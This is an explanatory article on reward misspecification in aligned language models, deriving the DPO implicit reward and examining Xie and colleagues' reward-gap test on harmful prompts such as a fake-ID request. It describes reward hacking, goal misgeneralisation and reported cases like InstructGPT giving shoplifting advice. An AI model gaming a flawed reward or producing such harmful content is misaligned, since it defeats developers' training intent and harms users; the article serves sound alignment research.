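# Reward misspecification in aligned language models: whether the learned reward differs from the intended one on harmful prompts

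## What reward misspecification means for a language model

Reward misspecification occurs when an AI system's reward ranks outcomes differently than its designers intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. For a chat model, the outcomes are responses to a prompt, and a misspecified reward scores a worse response higher than a better one. Safety researchers worry most about harmful prompts, where the better response is usually a refusal.

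*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of someone who asks how to create a fake ID. One possible response declines in a sentence or two, and another lists materials and steps. The developers want the refusal to rank first. It is hard to establish whether training produced that ranking, because the developers' preferences reach the model through several stages of training, and each stage can distort them.

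### How a text predictor becomes an aligned model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. This product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer, so researchers take its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response.

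A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may not answer a question at all. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reprints an example in which the base model GPT-3 was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. It continued with more questions, including one about getting away with murder. This is a reasonable guess at what would come next on a web page, but it doesn't answer the question.

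*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The stages OpenAI used are still the standard account of this process. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers questions and usually serves as the reference model for the later stages.

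Demonstrations show what a good response looks like, but they don't show which of two responses is better. So the contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. To get from pairs to scores, researchers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and call the rewards of two competing responses $r_1$ and $r_2$. The probability that a labeller prefers the first response is then

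$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference counts: adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. A reward of 3 for the refusal therefore means nothing until one knows the reward of the instructions for the same prompt.

An explicit reward model is a network that outputs these numbers. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, and trained it to output a single score for a prompt and a response. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If a labeller preferred the refusal to the forging instructions, minimising this loss raises the refusal's score relative to the score of the instructions.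 OpenAI's reward models had 6 billion parameters, while the largest model whose responses they scored had 175 billion.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of that field) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The full objective also contains a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

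Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence is a response's log-probability under $\pi$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over responses generated by $\pi$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is there partly because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, which can happen without it.

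Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of these steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs, raising the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. DPO still fits a reward, but without a separate reward network.

Human labels are no longer the only source of training signal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys pipelines in which another AI model supplies the preferences, and others in which a program such as a unit test or a maths checker supplies the score. A unit test can't determine whether a model should have helped with a forged card, so on harmful prompts the signal still depends on human judgement or a model's imitation of it.

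### Three quantities called "reward"

Papers in this area use the one word for at least three things, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

The intended reward is the ranking of responses that the developers wanted training to enforce. Nobody writes it down in full. It clearly puts refusal first for the forged card request, but the developers might disagree about the ranking for many other requests, such as a novelist asking how forgers work.

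Anyone who has the explicit reward model can easily score the refusal and the instructions with it and compare the two numbers. Outsiders seldom have the model. Xie and colleagues point out that alignment typically involves several opaque phases, which leaves the underlying reward function unavailable.

The implicit reward for a response is, up to a scale factor, the log of the ratio of the aligned model's probability for that response to the reference model's. It roughly measures how much training raised or lowered the response's probability. Xie and colleagues apply it to any model fine-tuned from the reference, including models whose developers never trained a reward model.

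"Learned reward" covers both the explicit scores and the implicit reward, which can differ even when they come from the same data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on identical preference datasets, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each kind ranked new pairs as the labels did. The explicit model matched the labels more often in 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and in more than 90% on pairs from other datasets. So if the implicit reward ranks the forging instructions first, an explicit reward model trained on the same labels might not.

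### A wrong ranking at one prompt

Researchers studied reward misspecification before the idea was applied to chat models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four reinforcement-learning environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing network size or training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In such experiments, the researchers know exactly where the reward is wrong because they introduced the flaw themselves.

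With a language model nobody writes the reward by hand, so the flaw has to be found from the outside. Xie and colleagues carried the idea over with a definition that needs only two responses. Take a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that people judged better and a response $y^-$ that they judged worse. The reward is misspecified at $x$ if

$$r(x,y^-) > r(x,y^+).$$

Wang and colleagues use a similar definition, in which a reward is misspecified when it doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective.

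This notion of misspecification is usefully narrow. It concerns only the order in which the reward ranks responses, which fits the Bradley-Terry model, where the absolute reward values carry no information. The order can also change from prompt to prompt. A reward can rank the refusal first for the plain request about a forged card but second once the user adds an odd phrase at the end. Calling a model's reward "misspecified" is therefore not very informative without naming the prompts and responses involved.

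### Wrong signal or bad generalisation

Xie and colleagues name two causes of misspecification. The reward may fail to generalise to prompts that alignment training did not cover, or noisy preference data may have specified it incorrectly from the start. The definition does not distinguish between these failures, because both produce the same inequality.

The plainest case of a wrong reward signal is a software bug. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. The model learned to maximise the reversed reward, and its output was what the paper calls "maximally bad". More recently, for *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers deliberately trained reward models on 1,000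 pairs with the harmful response marked as preferred. Here too the training worked as designed, but the labels were wrong. When tested on 799 other pairs, the reward models favoured the harmful response far more often than language models trained on the same pairs did.

Bad generalisation can happen even when the feedback is correct, because more than one goal can fit that feedback and the agent may learn the wrong one. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, often alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent learned to follow the bot, which worked until the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order. The agent followed that one too and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards.

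In the forged card example, the reward could be misspecified in a similar way if labellers see thousands of harmless questions, for which they sensibly prefer informative answers, but few harmful ones. "Informative is better" would then fit the data almost as well as "informative is better unless the request is harmful", and the reward would apply the simpler rule to a request that no labeller judged.

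In a real system, it is hard to tell a misspecified reward from poor generalisation, as InstructGPT illustrates. GPT-3 had merely continued the grocery-store question, but InstructGPT answered it with a paragraph of advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues first suggest that the model generalised poorly because it probably saw few harmful questions in fine-tuning. They also suggest that labellers may have preferred the shoplifting advice. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". If labellers did prefer the advice, the model generalised correctly from a training signal that differed from what its developers intended. One InstructGPT author told Shah and colleagues that the labels on such questions were probably quite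 noisy, with some labellers favouring the harmful answer and some not. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case remains unclear.

The labels would distinguish a wrong reward signal from bad generalisation by the model. If people following the training instructions would have picked the harmful answer, the signal was wrong, and the remedy is new instructions and new labels. If they would have picked the refusal, the model generalised badly, and the remedy is a wider range of training prompts, which is one of the measures that Shah and colleagues suggest.

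Misspecification and bad generalisation can occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that is given an imperfectly specified goal and then also generalises badly from it. Whether a failure counts as misspecification can also depend on the stage of training. If the labels are right but the reward model generalises badly from them, the language model receives a wrong signal, because it learns from the reward model. The labels were still correct, so a claim that "the signal was fine" is ambiguous unless it specifies the stage.

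Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective that designers intend, the objective they train on, and the objective that best describes the resulting behaviour. An explicit reward model belongs to the second category. The implicit reward is closer to the third because it is computed from the finished model's probabilities. A wrong ranking in the implicit reward is therefore harder to trace, since it could have entered at any step between the intended objective and the finished model.

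### How reward hacking differs

A misspecified reward has errors in it, and reward hacking can result when a policy is optimised against that reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if the proxy (the reward in use) and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but not hackable, because it never strictly reverses the true order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

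*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently, as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. By that definition, a chat model could occasionally give instructions for forgery without counting as reward hacking, as long as training had increased its true reward overall.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a misspecified reward as $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is true acceptability, $s$ is a spurious feature that labellers happened to reward, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose $s$ is the amount of detail and $\alpha$ is 0.6. A refusal with $q = 1$ and $s = 0$ scores 0.6, and full forgery instructions with $q = 0$ and $s = 1$ score 0.4, so the reward ranks this pair correctly. But a hedged, highly detailed answer with $q = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.7,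 the highest of the three. Testing only the first pair would not reveal the problem, but a policy optimised for this reward would tend to drift towards the hedged answer.

Conversely, a reward may rank the forging instructions first without any policy exploiting the error, because that prompt never comes up in training or because the KL penalty keeps the model close to its reference. Researchers do not always distinguish these terms. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking, whereas Shah and colleagues separate it from failures of the reward.

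For harmful prompts, the question is whether the learned reward still ranks the harmless answer first and, if it doesn't, what that shows. Xie and colleagues check the ranking by subtracting the implicit reward of a harmful response from that of a harmless one. They take the strong position that misspecified rewards are the primary cause of aligned models' vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A wrong ranking in the implicit reward is compatible with that view, but also with noisy labels, thin coverage of harmful requests, and possibly even small differences in how the two responses were worded.

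## How a reward is inferred from two models' log-probabilities

Xie and colleagues use a short algebraic derivation to compute the reward gap. If training maximised a reward minus a KL penalty, and reached the best possible model under that objective, the reward can be derived from the trained model and the reference model. Nobody disputes the algebra, but the two assumptions may not hold.

### From the training objective to the log-ratio

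For a single prompt $x$, the objective is to find the distribution $\pi$ over responses that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

This is the reinforcement-learning objective from before, with the averages written out as sums. Rafailov and colleagues solve it by turning it into a question about a single KL divergence. Dividing by $-\beta$ changes the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ lets the reward move inside the logarithm. The quantity to minimise is then

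$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Its sum is $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, known as the partition function. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

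The quantity to minimise equals the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, only the divergence matters. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. A small $\beta$ makes these multipliers extreme, and a very large $\beta$ leaves the reference model almost unchanged.

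Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is a problem, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that enumerating them all is impractical. But $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

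$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right].$$

Le, Shu and colleagues (2024) call this the "implicit reward pairwise difference" in *iREPO*. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model. Xie and colleagues' reward gap is the same quantity without the factor $\beta$. Because $\beta$ is positive, leaving it out changes the size of the gap but not its sign.

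### A worked example with three responses

Suppose the fake ID request has only three possible responses and $\beta = 1$. The reference model usually complies, but the reward is higher for refusal.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.5 | −2 | 0.068 | 0.062 | −2.08 |
| Refuse | 0.3 | +1 | 0.815 | 0.753 | +0.92 |
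| Other | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.185 | −0.08 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 1.083$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the trained probabilities. Each log-ratio equals the corresponding reward minus $\log Z$, which is 0.08. Subtracting the same constant from all three rewards leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the log-ratios for refusing and complying differ by 0.92 − (−2.08) = 3, as the original rewards do.

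The third row shows that a negative log-ratio for one response doesn't mean the reward penalised it. The "other" response had a neutral reward, but its probability fell from 0.2 to 0.185 because probabilities must sum to 1 and the refusal's probability rose.

The gap measures how much training changed the odds of refusing over complying, not how often the trained model refuses. The reference model's odds were 0.6 to 1, and the trained model's are about 12 to 1, an increase by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. A model can have a positive gap and still mostly comply. If the reference model complied 90% of the time and refused 1% of the time, and the trained model complied 80% of the time and refused 10% of the time, the gap would be about +2.4.

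### What the log-ratios leave undetermined

The scale of the reward is unknown unless one knows $\beta$. Doubling all three rewards in the example and setting $\beta$ to 2 would produce the same trained model. A gap of 3 could therefore come from a reward difference of 3 with $\beta = 1$ or 0.3 with $\beta = 0.1$.

The log-ratios also don't show how the reward for a response to one prompt compares with the reward for a response to another. Adding 5 to every reward for the fake ID request would multiply $Z$ by $e^5$ but wouldn't change the trained probabilities or the Bradley-Terry preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a per-prompt amount $f(x)$. If a good answer to a recipe request has a log-ratio of 0.4, the refusal's log-ratio of 0.92 doesn't show that training rewarded refusing the fake ID request more than answering the recipe request.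 Differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt can still be compared across prompts if the same $\beta$ applied to both prompts.

Reinforcement learning researchers had already studied how much behaviour can reveal about a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) considered several kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data. For each kind, they worked out which changes to the reward would leave the evidence exactly the same, because no amount of that evidence could rule those changes out.

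If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour doesn't show how much better that action is. When a model refuses every time, for example, the reward for refusing might be ahead by 3 or by 0.001. If an agent instead takes better actions more often, but not always, the frequencies give information about the size of the difference. A language model trained with a KL penalty is similar to this second kind of agent. Skalse and colleagues show that the second kind of agent's behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change. The first is a change in how reward is divided among the random outcomes of an action, which doesn't matter for text because the chosen token fully determines what comes next. The second is "potential shaping", which assigns a number to every state and adds to each step's reward the number for the state it reaches (discounted, if later rewards count for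 less) minus the number for the state it leaves. If the prompt is the starting state and the whole response is a single action that ends the episode, potential shaping subtracts the same amount from the reward of every response to that prompt, which is the per-prompt constant described earlier.

If each token counts as an action, potential shaping can also move reward from one token to another without changing the difference in total reward between whole responses. We therefore can't tell from the trained model whether it was rewarded for the opening words of a refusal or for the refusal as a whole.

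Different labels could remove some of this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that noisy comparisons between episodes with different starting points would leave only one constant, shared by all episodes. The preference pairs used for language models compare responses to the same prompt, so they leave a separate constant for each prompt. This ambiguity cannot reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, and the definition of misspecification depends only on that order. The sign of the gap is therefore reliable if the derivation's assumptions hold.

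### Any two models define a reward

The formula gives a reward for any two models that assign positive probability to every response, whether or not its assumptions hold. This implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. With this reward, $Z(x)$ is the sum of the trained model's probabilities, which is 1, so the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is exactly the trained model.

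If we swap the two models in the example and use the aligned model as the reference, the original reference model has log-ratios of +2.08 for complying, −0.92 for refusing and +0.08 for the other response. It looks as if it was trained with a reward for helping with forgery, though nobody trained it that way.

The formula alone therefore can't show that training used a reward. A negative gap means that the harmful response's probability grew by a larger factor between the two models (or shrank by less) than the harmless response's. Xie and colleagues' claim that misspecified rewards make models vulnerable to adversarial prompts needs separate evidence about training or behaviour.

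The log-ratio matches a reward used in training, up to $\beta$ and the per-prompt constant, only under several conditions, most of which real models don't meet. Training must have produced the aligned model from the chosen reference using a single objective, and must have reached that objective's optimum, which the model must be able to represent. Training must also have covered the prompt, and the responses must be probable enough for training to have affected their probabilities.

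### Several training stages and the wrong reference

The right reference model is the one used in the KL penalty or the DPO loss. Comparing against an earlier model mixes the effects of several training stages, because their log-ratios add up.

Suppose a base model complies with probability 0.01, refuses with probability 0.15, and does something else the rest of the time. Fine-tuning on helpful demonstrations turns it into the reference model in the table, which complies with probability 0.5 and refuses with probability 0.3. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the correct reward to its optimum, as before. Comparing the final model with the base model gives a log-ratio of 1.83 for complying and 1.61 for refusing, a gap of −0.22. The reward therefore counts as misspecified, even though the final model refuses twelve times as often as it complies. The gap is negative because the demonstrations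 raised compliance fifty-fold and refusal only twofold, and reinforcement learning offset most, but not all, of that difference.

The implicit reward can fairly be called correct here, as a summary of all the training after the base model. The gap is then a property of the whole pipeline and doesn't indicate an error in the final stage's reward, which had none. The same applies when developers run several rounds of reinforcement learning, each starting from the previous round's model. The total is the sum of the rewards, each divided by its own $\beta$, so a correct safety reward with a large $\beta$ can contribute less than a helpfulness reward with a small one.

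Finding the right reference model can be hard even for a simple pipeline. In their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used preference data whose responses came from an unknown model, so they made a reference by fine-tuning the open model Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses. They then ran DPO from that reference. Someone with only the finished model and the public Pythia-2.8B would measure the combined effect of fine-tuning and DPO.

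### Training that stops early

Early stopping means ending training before it reaches the optimum, and practitioners do it routinely. A simple model of learning shows what it does to the gap. Let the model keep an adjustable score for each of the three responses, and let it convert scores to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. A step of gradient ascent then changes each score by the step size times the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. (The KL penalty has no effect on the very first step, because the model still equals its reference.)

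In the table's example, the average reward under the reference model is −0.7. A step of size 0.1 produces a gap of about 0.12 between refusing and complying, while the reward difference is 3. If training stopped there, the model would look almost indifferent between the two, even though the reward was correct.

The inferred reward gap can even start out negative. In a variant of the example, the "other" response is a partial answer that leaves out some of the steps for forging the card. The rewards are still −2 for full instructions, 0 for the partial answer and +1 for the refusal, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The average reward is now −0.95, so both the partial answer and the refusal are above average and training raises both. But the partial answer is nine times as likely as the refusal, so its score rises more. After one step of size 1, its probability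 rises from 0.45 to 0.66, while the refusal's rises only from 0.05 to 0.053. The inferred reward for the refusal minus that for the partial answer is then −0.33. With $\beta = 1$, training to the optimum would bring this gap to +1. The reward was right throughout and the gradient was exact, so the negative gap came only from stopping early.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong et al., 2025) points out a more basic problem with DPO. Many public datasets contain only one label for each pair of responses, so one response wins 100% of the time. The DPO loss on such a pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times the reward gap. The loss falls from 0.13 at $z = 2$ to 0.007 at $z = 5$ but never reaches zero, so the optimal gap is infinite regardless of the reference model. A model with a finite reward gap therefore can't have been trained to its optimum on these pairs.

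In practice, early stopping and weight decay (a technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero) keep the gap finite. Hu and colleagues say these constraints can obscure DPO's link to the original reinforcement-learning objective. On a pair from the training set, the sign of the gap should still follow the label if training went well, but its size depends heavily on when training stopped. This fits Skalse and colleagues' result that comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, not their sizes, unless the comparisons are noisy and their error behaviour is known.

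Hu and colleagues also make a broader objection to DPO and its variants, which matters less here because it concerns whether DPO finds a good model and doesn't affect the inference of the reward. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if such a method improves a model on prompts where the reference was poor, it must also move the model away from the labellers' preferences on prompts where the reference's probabilities already matched them. If labellers favour refusal 75% of the time and the reference already refuses three times as often as it complies, DPO with $\beta = 1$ still pushes the odds from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1. That may be bad training, but the log-ratios still give the labellers' reward difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

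### Models that cannot represent the optimum

The derivation lets $\pi$ be any distribution, so training can raise or lower each response's probability separately. But a real network generally can't do this, because it shares its weights across all prompts and responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when the true reward lies outside the set of implicit rewards that a network can express. The paper calls DPO "misspecified" in this case, using the word in its statistical sense. This kind of misspecification can cause the learned reward to rank responses wrongly, but it is not the same as a wrong ranking.

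The proof uses a tiny model with three responses and one adjustable parameter $\theta$. The responses have probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first always lowers the second. For the fake ID request, let the first response be a partial answer with a true reward of 1, the second a refusal with a reward of 2, and the third full instructions with a reward of 0. Training starts from equal probabilities. Suppose almost all the comparisons in the data are between the partial answer and the full instructions. Labellers correctly prefer the partial answer, so DPO raises $\theta$ until the implicit rewards are close to 1 for the partial answer, 0 for the full instructions and −1 for the refusal, which now ranks last even though its true reward is the highest.

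The training process had none of the usual faults. The labels followed the true reward, the data were unlimited, the reference model gave each response a probability of one third, and the optimisation was exact. If most of the data had instead compared the partial answer with the refusal, DPO would have ranked those two correctly but put the full instructions above the partial answer, because one parameter can't fit all three.

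Reinforcement learning with the correct reward does better at training this model, since it never lowers the average reward, but the reward inferred from the model's log-ratios is still wrong. Training lowers $\theta$ to favour the refusal, which takes probability from the partial answer and leaves the probability of the full instructions nearly unchanged. The implicit reward therefore ranks the full instructions above the partial answer, while the reward used in training ranks them below it. Gopalan and colleagues explain that, in general, training a limited model on many different rewards can produce the same policy, and these rewards may differ by much more than a constant per prompt. In this example, for small changes from the reference, the reward of the full instructions has no effect on the result.

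It isn't clear how often this happens in large models. The theory requires only that a model have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, which is true of large models, but they can probably adjust three responses to one prompt more freely than a model with a single parameter can. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a modified method, AuxDPO, which gives each training response an extra adjustable term so that the model's weights don't have to absorb the mismatch. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one preference dataset and tested it on another, RewardBench 2. DPO improved accuracy by 14% relative to the starting model, and AuxDPO by 32%. This suggests that the mismatch lowers accuracy in practice, although the extra terms might help for other reasons, and the experiment didn't measure how many rankings DPO had reversed.

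### Improbable responses and unseen prompts

The formula requires the reference model to give each response a nonzero probability. Very small probabilities also cause problems in practice, partly because a few very improbable tokens can dominate the log-ratio and partly because training does little to make such probabilities accurate.

The pressure is weak when $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. With the table's reference probabilities and rewards, the optimal model's probability of complying is about $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$. A model whose probability of complying was $10^{-10}$ would behave the same in any feasible test and score almost exactly as well on the objective, but its inferred reward difference, after multiplying by $\beta$, would be 2.35 instead of 3. Reinforcement learning would be unlikely to correct this, since it learns from the model's own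 responses, and the model would comply about once in ten billion attempts.

Real responses are even less probable. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a joint probability of about $10^{-30}$, so training will almost never sample the same long response twice. The log-ratio of a specific refusal or a specific set of forging instructions therefore depends on how training on other responses changed its probability. The three-response example doesn't show this dependence because training can sample every response many times.

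Prompts that training never covered are the extreme case. The objective is an average over training prompts, so it doesn't constrain the responses to any other prompt, and every distribution over those responses is equally optimal. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation therefore holds only for training prompts. The log-ratios still have values on other prompts, but these come from generalisation, which Lin and colleagues found to be weaker for implicit rewards than for explicit ones. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that when a reward is learned in one environment and used in a very different one, its behaviour there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. Adversarial prompts are usually ones that training didn't cover, since attackers search for wording that safety training didn't anticipate.

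## The reward gap on harmful prompts and the backdoor test

Xie and colleagues apply the log-ratio formula to harmful and adversarial prompts. Their reward gap, $\Delta_r$, is the implicit reward of a harmless response $y^+$ minus that of a harmful response $y^-$. The per-prompt constant cancels in this difference, so they can compare the gap for the same request with and without an extra string at the end. They treat a gap "close to or below 0" as a sign of misspecification, but only a negative gap means that the harmful response is ranked higher, and their misspecification rate counts only negative gaps.

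### A change in the odds

Grouping the gap's four probabilities by model makes it easier to interpret:

$$\Delta_r = \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi(y^-|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}.$$

The first term is the aligned model's log-odds of the harmless response over the harmful one, and the second is the reference model's. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls these the policy margin and the reference margin. The gap is the difference between them, so it measures how much the log-odds changed, not their final value.

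Suppose, for simplicity, that there is only one possible refusal and one possible harmful answer, and that the remaining probability belongs to other replies.

| What training did | Aligned model: refuse / comply | Reference model: refuse / comply | Aligned log-odds | Reference log-odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a compliant model refuse | 0.60 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.20 | +3.40 | −3.00 | +6.4 |
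| Weakened a cautious model | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.05 | +1.10 | +2.08 | −0.98 |
| Improved a very compliant model, but not enough | 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.001 / 0.50 | −2.08 | −6.21 | +4.1 |

In the top row, the gap and the behaviour agree. In the middle row, the gap is negative, so the reward counts as misspecified, but the aligned model still refuses three times as often as it complies. Before training, the reference model refused eight times as often as it complied. The bottom row is more worrying in practice, because the model gives the harmful answer 40% of the time even though the gap is well above zero.

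DPO can leave a model in the state shown in the bottom row. The size of its update on a preference pair is proportional to a weight, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta_r)$, which is 0.5 when training begins and shrinks as the gap $\Delta_r$ grows. Yuan and colleagues give an example with $\beta = 1$, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The gap is +2 and the weight has dropped to about 0.12, although the model still assigns the worse response a higher probability. They call this "premature satisfaction". In the bottom row, the weight would be under 0.02 with $\beta = 1$ but about 0.40 with $\beta = 0.1$, so how early DPO's updates shrink depends a good deal on $\beta$.

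In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability. They distinguish it from reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users get samples from the model, not from the probability ratio that defines the implicit reward. Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Zephyr 7B DPO and other public models had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets.

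Chen and colleagues show that perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the better response by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of labellers who prefer that response. The reference model in the bottom row complies 500 times as often as it refuses. With $\beta = 1$, 99.8% of labellers would have to prefer the refusal for the trained model to refuse as often as it complies. With $\beta = 0.1$, about 65% would be enough. On one validation set, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfectly trained versions of four public models would typically rank more than 90% of pairs correctly. The actual models ranked 40–42% correctly, or 53–54% after an adjustment for length. They also found that DPO rarely corrects a ranking that the reference model has wrong.

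These datasets mostly concern general quality, so the percentages don't directly apply to harmful prompts. But the percentages still make it hard to treat a positive reward gap as proof of safety.

### Long answers count for more

The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens, and on harmful prompts the refusal and the harmful answer usually differ in length. Suppose training raised the log-probability of each token in a 10-token refusal by 0.5, and of each token in a 150-token harmful answer by 0.05. The refusal gains 5 and the harmful answer gains 7.5, so the gap (refusal minus harmful answer) is −2.5.

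A log-probability gain of 0.5 raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.82, which looks like an effect of safety training. A gain of 0.05 raises it only to about 0.53. Training the model to write like an assistant could easily produce this smaller gain in every sentence it writes, even if nobody rewarded harmful content. Over 150 tokens, these small gains add up to more than the larger gains on the refusal.

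Length can also inflate a gap in the other direction. If each token of the harmful answer had lost 0.05, the gap would be +12.5. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that the absolute size of the implicit reward grows with response length. They study mathematics, where wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones, and conclude that the implicit reward is unreliable for telling the two apart.

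The problem seems to be worse for text a model wrote itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports, drawing on earlier experiments, that the implicit reward of a standard DPO model correlates only weakly with length on data like its training pairs, but substantially on responses sampled from the trained model. Xie and colleagues' tests rely on such samples.

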